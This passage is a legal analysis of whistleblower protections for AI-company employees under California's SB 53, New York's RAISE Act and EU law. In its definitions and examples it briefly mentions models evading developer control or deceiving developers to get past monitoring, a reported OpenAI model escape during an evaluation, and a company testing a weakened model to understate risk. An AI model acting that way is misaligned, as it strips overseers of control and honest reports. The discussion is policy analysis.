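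The Act covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which are four kinds of event that it lists. A covered employee may report a danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that her company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The phrase probably means the same as the federal "substantial and specific danger", so a Californian judge may well borrow the Federal Circuit's factors of likelihood, timing and consequences. If so, a covered employee must describe a danger as specific as the one Teresa Chambers described on the parkway, and it must also threaten a far larger disaster than Chambers had to show.

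A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General. That matters little, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Luskin and LawAI both question whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. LawAI also points out that the list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send their incident reports there.

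Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report these matters internally. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but LawAI notes that she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under the new section. An employee who honestly but unreasonably fears a catastrophe may therefore use the channel, but she has no claim under that section if her employer identifies and fires her.

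### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
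2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list doesn't cover discrimination or misinformation, however many people they affect. It also doesn't cover most harm to users, such as harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice.

The definition covers only some misuse. It can cover a terrorist who directs a model to make a nerve agent, because the weapons item doesn't require the model to act alone. The cyberattack item does require this, and LawAI observes that an attack directed by a human therefore falls outside the definition at any scale. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, approving each step, and 500 people die. A covered employee who foresaw this could not report it as a catastrophic risk. She probably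 could if the criminal gave the model one instruction and left it to carry out the attack alone. This gap will shrink as attackers hand more of the work to their models, but it is hard to see why how closely the criminal directs the model should decide whether the employee keeps her job.

The Legislature also excluded several kinds of harm, including harm from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A company accused of releasing a model that helps make pathogens will probably reply that every step appears in some published paper. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, argues against this reply that a search engine might lead someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a model can combine the information and guide the user through manufacture. An employee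 who has seen a model correct a user's laboratory mistakes has a good argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, because no library offers similar help.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin compares this to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but badly damaged people's health. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the Legislature added the exclusion. Because of the exclusion, an employee who thinks a military system built on her company's model could accidentally kill thousands of people may have no catastrophic risk to report.

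The Legislature also excluded falls in share value and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Without the exclusion for shares, an employee might meet the billion-dollar threshold just by predicting a one-day fall in the stock market.

The billion-dollar test may help whistleblowers less than it appears to, because a covered employee may report only a danger to public *health or safety*. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without anyone directing it would be a catastrophic risk under the definition, but the theft might not threaten health or safety. An employee could argue that public safety includes the security of people's savings, though a judge would have to stretch the phrase to agree. If that argument fails, the test will mainly affect what companies must assess and publish.

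The whistleblower provisions cover more models than the publishing duties do. The publishing duties concern frontier models, which exceed the computing threshold, but the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of *foundation models*, which are general-purpose models of any size. A covered employee at a frontier developer may therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models.

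### Forty-nine deaths and ten thousand

The threshold combines a minimum level of harm with a probability that the Legislature did not define. In each example below, the model does one of the three listed things.

| What the employee expects | Expected deaths | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly 49 deaths in one incident | 49 | No |
| A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths in one incident | 100 | Yes, if 1% is "material" |
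| A 0.1% chance of 10,000 deaths in one incident | 10 | Yes, if 0.1% is "material" |
| Almost certainly 60 deaths in one incident | 60 | Yes |
| Almost certainly 60 deaths across six incidents | 60 | No |
| Almost certainly 51 serious injuries and no deaths, in one incident | 0 | Yes |

The 1% chance of 10,000 deaths has an expected toll of 100, about twice that of the near-certain 49, so a law that could protect only one of these warnings should protect the one about the 10,000 deaths. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected toll falls to 10, and the two risks are equal at 0.49%. If a judge treats a probability below 0.49% as material, California will protect the warning with the lower expected toll and leave the other unprotected. If the judge requires a much higher probability, the Act may not protect warnings about biological weapons, which are among those the Legislature most wanted to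 hear.

LawAI criticises the wording for suggesting that a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough to raise with the government. A risk of exactly 50 doesn't qualify either. The criticism is right, but few employees could predict a toll so exactly. Suppose an employee's best estimate is 49 deaths, but she thinks every number from 30 to 68 is equally likely. The chance of more than 50 deaths is then 18 in 39, or about 46%. She has good reason to believe there is a material *risk* of more than 50 deaths, which is all this part of the definition requires. The threshold excludes her only if something keeps the toll from exceeding 50, for example if the danger is that a model will evade control while running a mine where 45 people work.

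Employees will have more trouble with the single-incident rule. If a model acting on its own attacked the networks of six hospitals in one night through a shared supplier, and ten patients died in each hospital, a judge would probably see one incident with 60 deaths. If it attacked them a month apart, the judge would probably see six incidents with ten deaths each, none of them close to the threshold. An employee might argue that the release of the model was the single incident. The wording undercuts that argument, because it refers to an incident "involving a foundation model doing" one of the listed things, and releasing a model is something the company does.

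### The four critical safety incidents

The four kinds of critical safety incident are:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

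Frontier developers must report these incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The same list also determines who is a covered employee, because the term includes only employees responsible for the risk of such incidents.

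The San Francisco Public Press instead treats the four listed incidents as the only safety issues an employee may report. Since three of them require harm to have occurred, it concludes that the law doesn't protect early warnings. Luskin similarly argues that people should be able to blow the whistle before a concern results in such an incident.

The text covers warnings made before harm occurs. The provision on what a covered employee may report refers to a danger resulting from a catastrophic *risk*, and a foreseeable risk exists before anyone is hurt. LawAI reads it this way too. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, whether the law protected employees who spoke up before harm occurred, he replied, "I think it would be before or after". His answer was tentative but correct for catastrophic risks.

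The San Francisco Public Press has a stronger argument about smaller dangers. If a covered employee foresees that a model will escape control and kill ten people, she can't report it as a catastrophic risk. After the deaths, the company must report the incident to the state, and any employee may report a failure to do so. The Act may therefore protect her only after ten people have died and her employer has failed to report the incident.

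The Act protects warnings that a catastrophic risk may materialise, which are one kind of warning about the risk of a critical safety incident. LawAI therefore states the gap a little too broadly in saying that the Act doesn't protect warnings about the risk of critical safety incidents. The unprotected warnings are those about thefts of model weights and losses of control that would hurt 50 people or fewer.

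An employee doesn't have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, because the Act requires only reasonable cause to believe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, overstated this requirement when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove the amount of damage. Employees do have to think about numbers that few engineers are used to estimating, and LawAI expects this to discourage people from speaking up.

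The text is unclear about who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The Labor Code's version of the list favours the broad reading, because a breach of a model's weights also counts there if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen weights are valuable, so a security engineer who guards them is plausibly responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident even if a theft would injure nobody. A head of product policy might or might not be covered.

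The developer's duty to report uses the stricter version, which omits property, so a theft that hurts nobody usually isn't a reportable incident. An escape that hurts nobody isn't either, unless it involves deception of the fourth kind. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI's duty to report might depend on whether the model had deceived the company and whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit" that deception. An employee who believed OpenAI had not told the state about such an escape would need a reasonable view on both points before she could call it a violation.

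### Safety promises as reportable violations

An employee does not have to meet the 50-death threshold if she reports that a large frontier developer broke its own published safety commitments. Every such developer must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is too dangerous, uses outside evaluators, reviews safeguards before release, and protects unreleased weights from theft. A company that departs from its framework breaks state law, and any employee may report this without showing that anyone would have been hurt.

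Suppose a company's framework promises that outside evaluators will test every new version of a model, but the company skips the test for a small update to meet a deadline. An engineer who isn't a covered employee can still report the skipped test, even if she thinks the update could kill ten people at worst, which is too few for a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that a former contractor can still download the company's best model could also report this if the framework promised to cut off such access. S. 1792 would protect that report even if the framework made no such promise.

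The Act also forbids every frontier developer, large or not, to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. If a company announces that its tests found that a model gives no serious help with biological weapons, and an employee has seen results showing the opposite, she may report the announcement. She doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to investors, as Frances Haugen's lawyers did. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the exemption doesn't apply.

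How much an employee can report this way depends on what her employer chose to promise. The Assembly committee's staff describe the Act as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without setting standards for managing them. Violations of a vague framework are harder to catch than violations of a detailed one, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vagueness. A developer may also delete a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. An employee could report a missing justification, but the Act doesn't define an adequate one.

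The framework also covers only catastrophic risks. If a company promises in a separate policy to direct suicidal users to a crisis line and then stops doing so, it hasn't breached its framework. An employee would have to rely on consumer law, as Devin Kim's lawyers partly did against xAI.

### How the Legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 began as a much shorter bill about whistleblowers and public computing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the March version as protecting any employee who reported a "critical risk". In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a longer version in a document also titled *SB 53*. The Legislature rewrote the bill again in early September, days before passing it.

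| | March 2025 | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Number of events | No limit | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Those the model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight |
| What an employee may report, besides violations | A critical risk | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
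| Who may report it | Any employee | Any employee, and outside firms that help manage the risk | Covered employees |

All three versions set the financial threshold at more than $1 billion. The July version separately defined "dangerous capability", with four entries. The Legislature merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk in September.

Halving the death threshold broadened the bill, but nearly every other change narrowed it. Suppose an engineer on a product team believes that criminals will use her company's model in a series of hospital attacks, directing each one themselves, and that the attacks will kill 200 people. Under the July version, she could have reported this if the attacks formed one scheme. Under the enacted law, she can't report it as a catastrophic risk because her job doesn't include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the criminals are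 directing the model, and the attacks are separate.

The September changes also left employees with fewer violations to report. In the July version, any unauthorised access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident, even if it hurt nobody. So was any use of deception against the developer's controls, except in a test designed to elicit it. Developers would have had to report both kinds of incident, and employees could have reported a developer that failed to. The Assembly committee's staff list this change among the ways in which the Legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list includes the contractors' loss of protection but omits the new limit on which employees may report a catastrophic risk.

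It isn't clear who asked for that limit. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press he couldn't recall the details, and his staff would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information.

### Is the threshold too high?

Gandhi defended the limits, arguing that if too many people qualify for protection, more of them will use it unfairly and companies will be "dragged in public or in private". LawAI is critical of the Act overall but sees one advantage in limiting who may report. The people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to judge a catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed than those of, for example, a salesman who overhears an alarming remark.

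These are reasons to limit who may report. They give much less support to a high death-toll threshold, because a safety researcher is just as well informed about a danger to 40 people as about a danger to 60. The risk of leaks doesn't support a high threshold either, since the Act already directs warnings to officials rather than the press. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing the reports on.

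Legal certainty is a better argument for a numerical threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the law needed a bright line. They called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective, particularly in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. A threshold of 50 deaths is clearer for an employee who already has a reliable estimate, but few employees are likely to have one, because the deaths haven't happened yet. LawAI describes catastrophic risk as "a high and difficult-to-calculate bar".

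The trade groups would have preferred to protect only reports of illegal conduct, and they claimed that existing law covered AI safety. They said the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protected reports of dangers to public health. But that federal law protects reports of fraud, so it would not help a biologist who reported a dangerous model if the company had been honest with its shareholders about it.

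Critics mainly object that other whistleblower laws don't require a minimum amount of harm. Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented and points to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law whose protection against retaliation has no monetary threshold. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that these let any employee or contractor report a safety hazard before it causes harm. California's own health care law protects workers who report suspected unsafe patient care. A hospital employee in California can therefore report a danger to one patient, but a developer whose model is used in many hospitals may be free to dismiss an employee who warns of 40 deaths.

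A high threshold makes more sense for what companies must assess than for what employees may report. A developer must know in advance which risks to assess and write about, and assessing every conceivable danger would be expensive and mostly useless. The committee's staff explain that they followed the advice of Governor Newsom's working group on frontier AI, which urged legislators to concentrate on *marginal* risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies. But a low threshold does much less harm in a whistleblower law, where the main result is that officials read some reports they don't need. The same working group suggested protecting reports on a broader range of activities than violations of law, and looked to the "good faith" reporting of risks in cybersecurity as a model.

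The Legislature could have kept the 50-death threshold for frameworks and used a lower one, or none, for employees. It would still have needed to define which risks employees may report. An undefined term such as "severe risk" would protect the warning about 49 deaths on most readings, but an employee with a less obvious concern would have to guess whether the law covered it, as she does with the "risk-related concerns" of the 2024 letter.

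### New York's RAISE Act

New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word but left out its whistleblower provisions. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended form that takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It also lists the same three kinds of model behavior, and its four critical safety incidents match those that Californian developers must report. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are also the same, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

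An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors who blew the whistle. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits those protections. The act still preserves rights under existing law, including section 740's protection for reports of a substantial and specific danger, which limits the harm from the omission.

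Under New York's section 740, an employee who is almost certain that a model will kill 49 people next month doesn't need to count the deaths, decide whether they form one incident, or be responsible for a particular kind of risk. The section also covers contractors, whom California's Legislature removed from its bill. California's test for lawful dangers includes wording very close to New York's but also requires a catastrophic risk, so it is hard to think of a warning about a lawful danger that California would protect and New York would not.

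The RAISE Act still matters to whistleblowers because it creates duties that employees can report a developer for breaching. Some are stricter than California's. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, counted from no later than when it has enough information to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In California it usually has 15 days from discovery. If a company hides an incident, an employee in New York may be able to report a violation on the fourth day, while one in California may have to wait until the sixteenth. New York also requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it *handles* each subject in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it *approaches* them. A company that has to give details will make more promises that employees can check.

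### What a federal law would change

A federal law could change what employees in both states may report even if it didn't mention whistleblowers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, section 1102.5 would let employees in California report breaches of the new federal duty to report incidents, even if S. 1792 never passed. Elsewhere, employees' protection would depend on their state's law or on any protection Congress added.

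Both states also let their agencies designate a federal law as a substitute for the state's own incident-reporting duty, but only if the federal standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal rules, but it violates state law if it fails to meet them. Its employees would therefore keep their right to report a hidden incident. If Congress defined incidents more broadly than the states do, for instance by including escapes that hurt nobody, these employees would have more to report under state law.

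A federal law could also displace the state ones, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the San Francisco Public Press. If a court struck down the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, the whistleblower sections might survive, because the Legislature made the Act severable. But most of the violations that ordinary employees can report under the Act would disappear, and the right to report a catastrophic risk would still belong only to covered employees. New York's section 740 applies to every industry and doesn't mention AI, so a lawsuit against AI regulations is less likely to affect it.

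## EU law: reporting breaches of an act that covers both rights and systemic risks

The European Union protects employees who report breaches of EU law, and it has extended this violation-based rule to AI by passing the AI Act, which imposes duties on companies. An employee in Dublin has to connect the danger she reports to one of those duties, which cover hiring software as well as models that could help someone make a weapon. She doesn't have to show that the danger is "substantial and specific", as she might in New York, or that it threatens more than 50 people, as she might in California.

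### The Directive and Article 87

The EU's general whistleblower law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It covers breaches of EU law in ten areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection, and an annex lists the relevant acts in each. It also covers breaches that harm the EU's finances or its internal market. At the end of 2024, the annex didn't mention the AI Act.

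Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" without singling out any part of the Act. The same rule therefore protects reports about an unlabelled deepfake and reports about a badly secured frontier model.

This protection began on 2 August 2026. Article 113 of the AI Act sets that as the general date of application, with earlier dates for some chapters but not the one containing Article 87. *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (Law Society Gazette, 2025) quotes a statement from the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirming the date.

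By then, some of the Act's duties had applied for a year or more. An employee who wanted to report a breach of them before August 2026 had to rely on another law. The Commission said that the Directive might already cover some AI matters through product safety, consumer, privacy or information-security law. The Directive's annex supports this. For example, it lists the General Data Protection Regulation, so an engineer who learned in 2025 that her company was unlawfully training a model on medical records could report it under the Directive. A colleague who learned that the company had never assessed whether the model could help make a biological weapon would have had much more trouble finding a listed law that covered the failure.

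AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the Directive covered the whole AI Act from the start because the AI Act is a product safety law. This is doubtful, since its annex covers product safety rules "as defined and regulated by" particular acts, and the AI Act isn't one of them. Article 87 would also have been unnecessary if AIWI were right.

A directive takes effect through national laws, which may be narrower than the directive requires. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, cite a 2024 Commission report which found that several countries needed to improve the material scope of their laws. They also warn that some countries may be slow to add the AI Act. An employee's lawyer would have to check the national statute as well as Article 87.

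### How likely must a breach be?

The Directive protects people who report information about "actual or potential breaches" that have occurred or are "very likely to occur", or about attempts to conceal them. This covers early warnings more clearly than section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which refers to information that discloses a violation. The breach can also be at another organisation the employee deals with through her work, such as a customer.

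The employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. The words "very likely" apply to the breach, not the harm. Suppose the biologist whose company's model helps with producing a pathogen hears from her manager that the company will release the model next week with no safeguards. The chance of an attack may be 1 in 1,000, which a judge in New York might call speculative. Under the Directive, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company is very likely to fail to mitigate the risk as the AI Act requires, and her manager's statement provides them.

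The American danger test can exclude a catastrophe for being improbable. The EU rule therefore avoids a serious weakness, but only if the AI Act contains a duty to deal with that catastrophe.

### The duties an employee can report

The AI Act sorts AI by use and capability, and most of its duties belong to one of the groups below. The examples are illustrative and assume that no exception applies.

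| Part of the AI Act | Example of a reportable breach | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | An employer uses AI to infer its staff's emotions from their faces | From February 2025, with two additions from December 2026 |
| Transparency | A company publishes a deepfake without a label | From August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A developer does not assess whether its model could help attackers | From August 2025 |
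| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | A vendor does not check its training data for bias | From December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | A manufacturer does not provide for human oversight | From August 2028 |

The prohibitions also cover some manipulation and some exploitation of vulnerable people, if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. They could cover a chatbot that deceives lonely users into harming themselves, but probably not one that sometimes gives bad medical advice by mistake. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the two new prohibitions, which concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. An employee who finds that an image generator produces such material will then be able to report a breach of the AI Act as well as a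 possible crime.

The AI Act's transparency rules address misinformation only in part. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, companies must label deepfakes, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 have longer to comply with the marking rule. An employee can report a missing label, but a chatbot that identifies itself as AI does not break these rules by telling a million people something false about a vaccine.

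### Systemic risks and serious incidents

The act covers catastrophic dangers mainly through its duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a *systemic risk* as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

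The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model's advanced capabilities could lead to 49 deaths in each of several countries, the risk might well be systemic, although none of those events would meet the threshold in California's SB 53. The definition also covers rights, so a frontier model that spread discrimination through thousands of hiring tools might qualify. The company could answer that much simpler models also discriminate, so the risk is not *specific* to high-impact capabilities.

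Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach of Article 55. An engineer who discovers that a former contractor can still download such a model could report this without showing that the company had promised to prevent such access.

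The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply. Its safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes possible or easier.
2. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
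3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible.
4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

The fourth risk, unlike SB 53, covers a propaganda campaign, but it probably doesn't cover a model's accidental errors. Discrimination and unemployment are not among the four. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have a good deal of discretion in doing so. An employee who thinks her employer has wrongly left a risk off its list therefore has a weaker case than one whose employer skipped a required test for biological weapons.

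The Code is voluntary, unlike the framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish, so departing from the Code does not automatically breach the AI Act. An employee who finds that her company has abandoned one of the Code's measures should explain why the company no longer meets its duties under Article 55. That argument would be awkward for a company that signed the Code to demonstrate compliance.

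The Act is also broad about harm that has already happened. Article 3(49) defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
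- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and the third item requires no physical injury. A frontier developer might therefore breach its reporting duty by concealing a user's suicide to which its model contributed. A model's escape is harder to classify. Nobody died when an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, so an employee would have had to show something like serious damage to property or an infringement of data protection rights. She might do better to report the weak controls that allowed the escape, because developers must mitigate systemic risks whether or not anything has gone wrong.

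### The postponed duties on hiring systems

The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, the same day as the whistleblower protection. A week earlier, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, took effect. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential change.

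Whistleblower protection applies before many of the duties whose breach an employee might want to report. Suppose an engineer in Berlin works for a company that sells hiring software, and finds in early 2027 that the model marks down older applicants and that nobody has checked the training data for bias. The AI Act's rules on data don't yet apply to the company, so the Directive protects her only if she can find a breach of another law it covers. A year later, she could report the failure to check the data as a breach of the AI Act.

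The best candidate is the GDPR, which requires companies to process personal data fairly and restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. She may have a breach to report if an employer uses the software to reject applicants without any human involvement, but her case is weaker if a recruiter reads every application and treats the software's score as advice.

EU equality law forbids age discrimination in hiring, but the Directive's annex doesn't list it. Equality law has its own protection for employees who complain within the organisation or bring legal proceedings, somewhat like Title VII in the United States. That protection may not cover the engineer, because her company did not reject the applicants itself and she may prefer to write to a regulator. National law may protect her, since the Directive lets each country extend protection to reports about other subjects.

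She could also argue that a breach in December 2027 is already "very likely". That would be plausible in November if the company had no plan to fix the model, but much less so in January, when the company still has most of a year to comply. Even in November, her argument may fail if the software is already on sale, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems marketed before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

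The Omnibus may help an employee who reports bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, so a company will find it harder to cite data protection law as its reason for not checking.

The delay matters less for the diagnostic tool that misses tumours in darker skin. Medical-device law already requires such products to be safe and to work as intended. A breach of it would probably count as a breach of product safety law under the Directive, so an employee could report it without waiting until 2028.

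### A danger the company has assessed and accepted

Some serious dangers will not involve a breach of the AI Act, even when all its duties apply. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model gives some help with making a nerve agent. The company adds a filter that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, records the remaining risk as acceptable and releases the model. An engineer believes five in every 100 is far too many to let through.

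The engineer could report the danger itself in New York, but in the EU she has to argue that the company has breached its duty to *mitigate* the risk. She may have a case, because the duty requires more than paperwork, and a useless filter would not satisfy it. But the Act doesn't fix how much risk may remain. If the company followed the Code and explained its decision, a regulator may conclude that it complied, and a court may then ask whether the engineer had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. Even with an excellent estimate of the danger, she is unlikely to have a clear answer on whether the company breached its duty.

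One defense of this result is that regulators, not individual employees, should decide how much risk a company may take. But a regulator can't properly review a company's decision if the only people who know the decision's weaknesses are afraid to describe them. Disagreements about acceptable risk are also likely to be common at a company that otherwise follows the rules.

The Directive softens its rule by defining breaches to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules it covers. Koivula and Koch describe this as protecting the "spirit of the law". Suppose the developer runs its required tests on a deliberately weakened version of the model so that its report to the authorities records a low risk. An employee could report that this defeated the purpose of testing, even if one reading of the Act permitted it.

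This provision seems to require an employee to identify a particular rule that the company has evaded, because the Directive refers to the purpose of "the rules". She might argue instead that any serious danger defeats the AI Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act also aims to encourage innovation. The engineer who dislikes the filter can't easily identify such a rule if the company tested its model honestly and openly accepted the remaining risk.

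A general duty of safety can make more dangers reportable as breaches. EU product safety law requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products, so a report that a consumer product is dangerous is also a report of a breach. An employee who expects a chatbot feature to kill ten users might rely on this duty, although her employer could dispute whether an online chatbot is a "product" under that law. If she succeeded, a rule that protects reports of violations would cover much the same warning as a rule that protects reports of danger, because a legislature had already made the danger unlawful.

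The law is least clear on models that a company uses only internally. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise solely from internal deployment. The AI Act, as reproduced by ETO, a research group that tracks AI laws, doesn't apply to models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". A company might claim that exemption for a model that it uses internally and only for AI research. Its employees might then have nothing to report under the Act if the model began to evade monitoring, even though such models are among the likelier places for a loss of control to start.

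### When an employee may tell the public

Unlike SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress, the Directive protects public disclosure, but only in certain cases. An employee may go public if she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The deadline is normally three months, but an authority can take up to six in justified cases.

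She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it risks irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

Someone with evidence of a catastrophic breach could meet these conditions fairly easily. The biologist whose company will release a dangerous model next week could reasonably describe the damage as irreversible, since the company can't recall a pathogen. The Directive also protects her from liability for revealing trade secrets, if she reasonably believed she had to disclose them to reveal the breach. This protection is close to the 2024 letter's fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort.

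The letter's signers wanted to protect "risk-related concerns", but the Directive still requires a breach. A researcher who tells a newspaper that the whole industry is heading for disaster is protected only if he can identify a breach of EU law, however urgent his warning. Koivula and Koch add that countries have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

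### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to the providers the Office supervises can report "harmful practices or other violations" anonymously and in any EU language. They can stay anonymous when answering the Office's questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the Office tells whistleblowers within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case.

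The tool doesn't cover every AI system. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. So the engineer in Berlin should probably write to a German authority, unless her company also built the underlying model.

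On 29 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model security and independent evaluations. Insiders could help it get answers. A developer risks a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information, so an employee who knows that an answer is false can report that as a further breach, whatever she thinks of the underlying risk.

A member of the public has fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a third channel, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A user can't use either tool to complain that a developer has ignored a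 systemic risk.

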